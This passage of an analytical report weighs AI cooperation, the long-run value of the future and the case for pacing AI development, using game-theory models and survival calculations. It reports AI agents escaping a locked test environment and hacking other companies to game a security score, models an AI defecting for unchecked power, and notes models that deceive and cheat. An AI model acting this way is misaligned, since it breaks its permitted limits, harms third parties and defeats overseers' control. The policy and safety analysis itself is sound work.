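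A more dangerous transition could also go with a more valuable future. If very efficient AI is possible, the transition will probably be faster and more dangerous, but a civilisation that survives it could do more good with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing, though they call the matter debatable.

### Expecting someone to judge you later

Agents can behave differently now if they expect to deal with each other later. Game theorists call this the shadow of the future. The expectation of a cooperative long run could therefore make the transition safer, if agents expect others to remember what they did.

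Suppose an AI has one encounter with a cooperative partner during the transition. With Skyrms's payoffs, it gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If a cooperative society then forms, it will last for 100 rounds, in which trusted agents get 2 points per round and known cheats get 1. The AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of this, so it expects five later rounds on average. Cooperating is then worth 2 + (5 × 2) = 12 points, and defecting is worth 3 + (5 × 1) = 8. Even an unlikely long run can be a strong reason to cooperate if it would last long enough.

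But defecting might make the AI so powerful that nobody could judge it. If it would then get a payoff of 3 in every later round, defecting is the better choice when the chance of becoming that powerful exceeds 40 per cent.

The later society would also have to care about the victims. AIs might punish each other for breaking contracts with AIs but ignore what they had done to people. And an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may not care about its reputation, although the developer may.

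In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano described a much stranger kind of judgement, in which a civilisation that couldn't build an AI it trusted might simulate other civilisations and hand over control only to one that seemed kind. The people inside the simulation wouldn't know they were in a test. He argued that we can't rule out being in one ourselves, which gives us some reason to treat other civilisations as we would want them to treat us. Christiano called the proposal "completely insane" and didn't try to defend it against that charge.

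### Disasters that leave survivors

The long run also affects *p*, because a disaster is final only if the survivors can't recover. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a smooth transition, a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves many survivors, and a 10 per cent chance of a final loss. Then *p* is 84 per cent if the survivors have an 80 per cent chance of still reaching the same long-run outcome, and 66 per cent if they have a 20 per cent chance.

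The survivors' chances of recovery depend partly on how wide the basin of cooperation is. In a stag hunt, for example, stag hunters recover from a shock only if their share stays above the tipping point. Finding out how large a shock society can absorb therefore requires studying the equilibrium and its basin as well as the shock.

### Is surviving enough?

Suppose *p* is 80 per cent, *R* is 0, and people can raise either *p* or *L* by five percentage points. If *L* is 0.9, raising *p* adds 0.045 and raising *L* adds 0.04, so the choice hardly matters. If *L* is 0.3, raising *p* adds only 0.015, because getting through the transition safely achieves less when the long run is poor, while raising *L* still adds 0.04.

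MacAskill and Trammell think the real situation is even more lopsided. In one of their estimates, the world has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but the future that follows is worth only 5 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising *L* by a percentage point then adds 19 times as much value as raising *p* by one. They think that improving the long run is much harder than preventing catastrophe but that far fewer people work on it, and that these two differences roughly cancel out.

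Their low figure for *L* depends on what they count as the best possible future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a world of a hundred billion happy, free people who have ended war and restored nature. Most people would call that a great success. On some moral views it would be close to the best possible future, so *L* would be high. On others, value keeps growing with the resources that people use well, so a civilisation that filled only one solar system would achieve a tiny fraction of what was possible. MacAskill and Assadi lean towards the second view, partly because it seems absurd that the value of a good deed today should depend on how well distant aliens are living.

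Cooperation between AIs prevents waste and war, but the AIs can still pursue worthless things together. They can also cooperate without people, as the readers who objected to Millidge's talk pointed out. Evidence that cooperation is stable therefore doesn't show that *L* is high.

### When the path picks the equilibrium

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that people who want to help the world should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if nearly all futures without a catastrophe are about equally good. Bostrom suggested that they might be, because many civilisations that start well enough could approach the best path over time.

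In this report's terms, he was suggesting that a very good future has a wide basin of attraction. If he is right, *L* is much the same whatever happens during the transition, as long as people survive it. Efforts to shape *L* directly would then be mostly wasted.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. They imagine an immortal dictator of the whole world who might never learn what is good, might learn it and not care, or might deliberately avoid arguments that could change his or her mind. Even without a dictator, groups with different values might divide up space, so that some of it went to good uses and some didn't. The total could then fall anywhere between the extremes.

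Their example of a strong world government shows how a safer path can lead to a worse place. Suppose such a government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing freedom and diversity. With *R* at 0, the total change is

(change in p) × old L + new p × (change in L)

If the old *L* is set to 100, this is 0.01 × 100 − 1 × 5 = −4. The government is still the better choice under maxipok, because only the chance of catastrophe counts.

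One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that most lasting arrangements that make the future worse would make it less than a tenth as good, and so would count as existential catastrophes. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The dispute is partly about how to classify outcomes. A permanent tyranny can count either as a failed transition or as a successful one with a low *L*, and the total is the same if the classification is consistent. But if most bad arrangements are as bad as the commenter thinks, avoiding catastrophe remains a good guide.

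The stag hunt shows why the path can matter even when everyone survives. Suppose there are two equilibria, worth 0.9 and 0.3, and the transition is equally likely to lead to either, so *L* averages 0.6. With *p* at 80 per cent, raising the chance of the better equilibrium by ten points adds 0.048 to the expected value, while raising *p* by five points adds 0.03. The starting conditions that determine which equilibrium is reached, such as who sets the first rules and who takes part, may last only a short time.

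Some people think only extinction has lasting effects. If they also call AI takeover bad for the long run, they are judging a civilisation of AIs to be worse than a human one. Forethought argues that people who can make that judgement may also be able to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

### If nothing ever settles

There may be no final equilibrium to value. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson doubts that any power could fix its values forever. He thinks this would require one AI to suddenly improve itself far beyond all its rivals, which he considers unlikely. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet competitors from other civilisations in about a billion years.

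An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that competition might keep changing what AIs want. An AI that takes risks when copying itself spreads faster than one that waits until it is certain the copies will share its values, but some of its descendants will want different things. The author sees at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely.

Forethought replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it always stops in one slot. AI could eventually end the deaths and new inventions that upset past rulers' plans.

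If the world never settles into one state, *L* has to be an average over time. A world that spends four-fifths of its time in a state worth 0.9 and the rest in one worth 0.3 has an *L* of 0.78. But each bad period is another danger to get through, so a single value of *p* no longer describes the risk.

The effects of the transition can last even if competition continues. The Forum essay notes that animals still carry features their ancestors acquired by chance hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Agents mostly have to adapt to other agents, so many different arrangements can be stable, and early events can affect which one develops.

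### What would cooperating AIs be worth without us?

The calculations so far have mostly set *R* to zero. In general, raising *p* by one percentage point is worth *L* − *R* points, so people who agree about the long run can still disagree about how much a safe transition matters if they assume different values of *R*.

Many people concerned about AI put *R* near zero because they imagine an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where "unaligned" means not sharing human preferences. He sees no clear reason to think unaligned AIs would be less likely than other AIs to be conscious, and says they might even be more conscious than people. He also doubts that humans would reliably use the universe to create as much happiness as possible, since few people seem to want that now. He concludes that the value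 of aligning AI is very uncertain and plausibly neutral for a total utilitarian, who counts all wellbeing equally whoever has it. He thinks alignment is much more clearly good if we care about the survival of the human species or about the people now alive.

A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expected most future minds to exist for reasons other than economic production. If so, the kinds of minds that those in charge chose to create would matter more than the kinds of workers the economy needed. The critic also expected people to become more altruistic if they reflected a lot, but conceded that no single consideration made a clear and strong case that unaligned AIs would be less valuable.

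Christiano takes a position between these two. In the 2018 post, he wrote that comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as comparing them to our children, as many people do when they expect to be happy with whatever AIs do. He suggested imagining an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He also argued that an AI might be able to suffer, so that people ought to treat it well, and still do nothing worthwhile with the universe.

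Even so, he thought some unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning that he would rather hand the world to them than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, such a successor must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs in general would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by not aligning them, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He still preferred alignment, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

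The Forum essay on competition gives a figure of 10 per cent. Its author expects competition to eliminate single-minded paperclip makers and leave something more like an alien species.

*R* could also be negative. A commenter on Christiano's post warned that an AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that could feel pain, if pain was an efficient way to control them. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with each other, and a singleton would have no such need. Several cooperating AIs might treat each other well but their workers badly. MacAskill and Trammell add that if aliens exist, an AI that spread worthless structures through space could take resources the aliens would have put to good use. That would be worse than if Earth had produced no such AI.

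If humans went extinct without an AI takeover, another civilisation could replace ours. Besides the better-than-even chance that another species on Earth would rebuild civilisation, Forethought estimates a chance of around 50 per cent that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. If both chances are 50 per cent, the chance that the region stays empty is only 25 per cent. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth 75 per cent less than it first appears.

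The table shows how much these views change the value of five more points of *p* when *L* is 0.9:

| What happens if humans don't get through | *R* | Value of five more points of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value follows | 0 | 0.045 |
| AIs achieve 10% as much | 0.09 | 0.041 |
| AIs achieve 25% as much | 0.225 | 0.034 |
| Others replace us 75% of the time and do as well | 0.675 | 0.011 |
| AIs do just as well | 0.9 | 0 |
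| AIs make the universe as bad as it could have been good | −0.9 | 0.09 |

The guesses of 10 and 25 per cent barely change the conclusion. A safe transition loses most of its long-run value only if a future without humans would be nearly as good as one with them. Even then, the people alive now would have good reason to want to survive.

If AIs will cooperate whether or not humans survive, and if that cooperation is valuable in itself, a prediction of cooperation raises both *L* and *R*. When both rise by the same amount, a safe transition is worth no more than before. The prediction makes a safe transition more valuable only if people share in the benefits of the predicted cooperation.

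Cooperation among AIs is valuable in itself only if they can have good or bad lives. If they can, peaceful trade is better for them than war, so cooperation raises *R*. Otherwise, a world in which every machine keeps its promises benefits nobody. Carlsmith thinks even locusts might be conscious, because consciousness might come with any mind that models itself and the world. He considers the question open, and evolutionary game theory can't settle it, because its equations describe how strategies spread whether or not the agents feel anything.

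## Would a slower transition be safer?

A slower transition would be safer if it made each year much less dangerous, or if people used the extra time to make the riskiest steps safer. Several leaders of AI companies now say they want to slow down. Critics reply that rules requiring a slowdown would mainly protect those companies, that rivals would carry on regardless, or that delay would lead to deaths.

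### Risk by the year and risk by the step

Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the distinction to AI. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. Two countries with missiles aimed at each other face it every year. Step risk comes from the change itself. Bostrom's example was a minefield, where running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

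The AI transition involves both risks that build up over time and risks that come with a particular step. If AI agents can break into computer networks faster than defenders can repair them, every month that this continues carries some chance of disaster. Handing a superintelligence control of weapons or power stations might go wrong on the first day, whether that day comes in 2028 or 2048.

Let *h* be the hazard, the risk of irreversible loss per year. The chance of getting through the whole period is

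S = exp(−∫h dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard from start to finish. A hazard of 10 per cent a year for five years adds up to 0.5, which gives a 61 per cent chance of survival. A hazard of 2 per cent a year for 30 years adds up to 0.6, which gives 55 per cent. The slower path is five times safer in any one year but lasts six times as long, so it is slightly more dangerous overall. To do better than the fast path, it would need a hazard below about 1.7 per cent a year.

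If the transition also has a step risk *s*, the chance of survival is (1 − *s*) times as large. In these examples, the slower paths have a lower step risk because people have had longer to prepare:

| Path | Yearly hazard | Years | Step risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 5 | 30% | 42% |
| Slow, with a lower hazard | 2% | 30 | 10% | 49% |
| Slow, with a much lower hazard | 1% | 30 | 10% | 67% |
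| Slow, with the same hazard as before | 10% | 30 | 10% | 4% |

Nobody has measured these hazards for AI, and much of the disagreement about slowing down is over whether extra time would lower them. The yeast survived a change made in two steps, but not overnight, because it used the extra days to adapt. People would also have to use the extra time to adapt.

### What would people do with the time?

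*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warns that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. Society might then need time to strengthen security and oversight, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, though it doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

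A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down so society could prepare for such abilities.

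In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited the same incident and feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. Amodei thought one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is mainly about step risk.

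Leicht's argument in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) depends more on state risk. Network defenders may still be dealing with one powerful model when a freely available equivalent appears, and passing a law can take longer than developing a new model. Slower progress would give both defenders and legislators time to catch up, even if nobody made the models safer. Leicht adds that it might spare AI companies a harsher crackdown later.

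A slower transition could also help players cooperate. They learn that cheating backfires by seeing what happens to cheats, and they can't easily learn this if the payoffs change before the consequences appear.

### A wait before building the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with a "speed limit". After training a model much more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still use the new model for safety research.

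The wait is meant to stop development times from shrinking towards zero. Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Six models then take 354 days, and the last takes less than six days. If the company must wait 75 days after each model before starting the next, all six take 729 days. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

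Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a rule imposing a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, and calls both figures highly uncertain.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the policy stays in place throughout the takeoff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

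Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the postponement let Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. That count is weak evidence of how serious the problems were, but a short delay can lower the hazard if people use it well.

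Governments could also slow AI by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or by requiring a model to pass safety tests before development continues. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Leicht, who thinks companies could easily get around those limits, would combine all three methods.

### Who would the rules protect?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The plan would require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators inside each company, all of which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Sacks had already dismissed the alarm in September (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

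In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every company had to wait equally long, the leader would stay ahead.

Parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. A company that wanted protection from regulators and courts would normally ask for the opposite.

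The risk of capture is a good reason to let someone other than the companies set and enforce the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone takes all the losses but shares the benefit with everyone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it may explain why Anthropic recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but has adopted only 14 itself. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors in a high-stakes race.

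Amodei hopes that a responsible company can start a "race to the top". When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

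An American law could bind every American company but not China. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough for Washington to slow its own companies soon, with or without a deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind China.

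The two governments may find it hard to trust each other. Chinese critics have called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect the slowdown was meant to preserve America's lead.

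### What does delay cost?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but so might waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and even ageing.

Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives a longer expected life than never launching it when

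(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait for safer AI. Suppose the risk of a launch today is 50 per cent. With Bostrom's lifespans, the wait that gives people now alive the longest expected life depends on how fast safety work lowers that risk:

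| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If safety hardly improves, people die during the wait for little gain. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the first capable system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Amodei's comparison with bacteria rests on the same idea, that researchers learn less from early pauses. But if AI can start improving itself or escape before anyone formally launches it, the system is already dangerous during the pause.

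Bostrom would also base the length of the wait on safety test results. In his model, a system's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk of catastrophe. Passing one test lowers the average estimate to about 20 per cent, while failing one raises it to about 80. The tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

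These calculations count only people who are already alive. In what appears to be his reply to a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the paper's support for moving quickly abhorrent.

The best wait is much longer for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival, because ordinary deaths don't end the species and so give no reason to hurry. If the risk from a launch falls by 10 per cent a year and all other extinction risks total 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from nine years to about 38. If those other risks total 1 per cent a year, perhaps because weaker AI is already dangerous, the best wait is about 17 years.

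Bostrom summarises a 2020 economic model of a similar trade-off by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which humanity is rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it, but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth raises the danger at first but shortens this period, so it can improve the odds of long-run survival. For AI, that would require people to turn new wealth into protection very quickly, and they might not have time in a takeoff of a year or two.

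In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides when to stop using it. Suppose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, the risk is 1 per cent a year, and people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer (logarithmic utility), the planner stops after 40 years, having accepted a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (a relative risk aversion of two), the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance. The best policy therefore depends heavily on how much people value getting even richer.

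A pause can also go wrong in ways these models leave out. Bostrom warns that work could move to secret or military projects, or that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful system of control, which could outlast the danger and lead to the kind of lock-in described earlier.

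### Making cooperation form sooner

Helping cooperation form sooner would shorten the dangerous period without speeding up AI. If the hazard is 10 per cent a year and ends once cooperation is established, getting there in three years instead of five raises the chance of survival from 61 to 74 per cent.

Verification helps because it shortens the time during which a cheat can profit. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player learns of the partner's cheating only after *k* rounds. Cooperation with a Trigger player then pays if

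δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where δ is again the chance of another round. With Skyrms's payoffs and one round a month, the requirement rises quickly:

| Time to detect cheating | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% |
| 2 months | 71% |
| 4 months | 84% |
| 12 months | 94% |

Companies whose rivals might overtake them within a year can't count on many more rounds, so slow inspections may not deter them from breaking promises. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do in banks. Anthropic has already begun to admit them. These evaluators could notice a broken promise much sooner than a regulator who reads quarterly reports. Leicht warns that even evaluators inside the companies may not understand what is happening if AI systems rapidly build their own successors.

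Reputation can also protect cooperators, but only if agents often know a partner's record. If an AI can cheat and return under a new name, records might have to follow its owner or developer as well. The records must also show that cheating fails, or agents may copy the cheaters, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

Small groups favoured cooperation both on the ring of players and in Willis and colleagues' simulations, so developers could let agents deal with a few regular partners before connecting them to thousands. But small groups can also spread defection quickly if defecting is the safer choice.

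Only a few companies are building the most advanced AI, which should make agreement easier. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop a few companies from making agreements at everyone else's expense, so outsiders would need a say in the terms.

### Keeping slower parties from falling too low

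People and institutions that adapt slowly need to avoid falling so far behind AI that they can't recover, but they don't need to keep up with it in everything. Suppose a group has 40 per cent of the votes on how society uses AI, needs 10 per cent to block decisions that would ruin it, and loses half its share every two years. It can protect itself for four years. Starting with 80 per cent would give it only two more years, while halving the rate of decline would give it four more. A guaranteed minimum of 10 per cent would protect it for as long as the guarantee held.

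The law could provide such a minimum, for example through a right to appeal to a human or a ban on taking people's homes. It would need real enforcement, which Britain's 1802 law for mill apprentices lacked. A right that AI systems enforce against other AI systems might also fail once people could no longer check the enforcers.

Resources set aside in advance help a group survive a bad period. In the opening example, fourteen years of food from its neighbours would have saved the village without farmland. Similarly, people could receive land, energy or shares in AI companies before their wages fell. This would work best if they held the resources directly and needed no permission from the companies or the state to use them, since a payment that someone else can stop offers little security. Even direct ownership depends on others respecting it, and in 2023 Millidge doubted that much smarter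 AIs would do so forever.

A lasting share of power addresses that weakness, because its holders can use it to defend their other protections. In the earlier example of 90 AIs and ten human institutions, the appeal rule would have spread if the institutions' ten votes had counted from the start. Reserving those votes would have been enough, even if the institutions acted more slowly than the AIs.

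Such a share has to be hard to take away, but if it can never change, it may protect whoever held power when the rules were written and exclude everyone who came later. A constitution could let people redistribute the reserved votes among themselves but require their consent to abolish those votes. People would have to secure that arrangement while AI companies and governments still needed their work, money or obedience.
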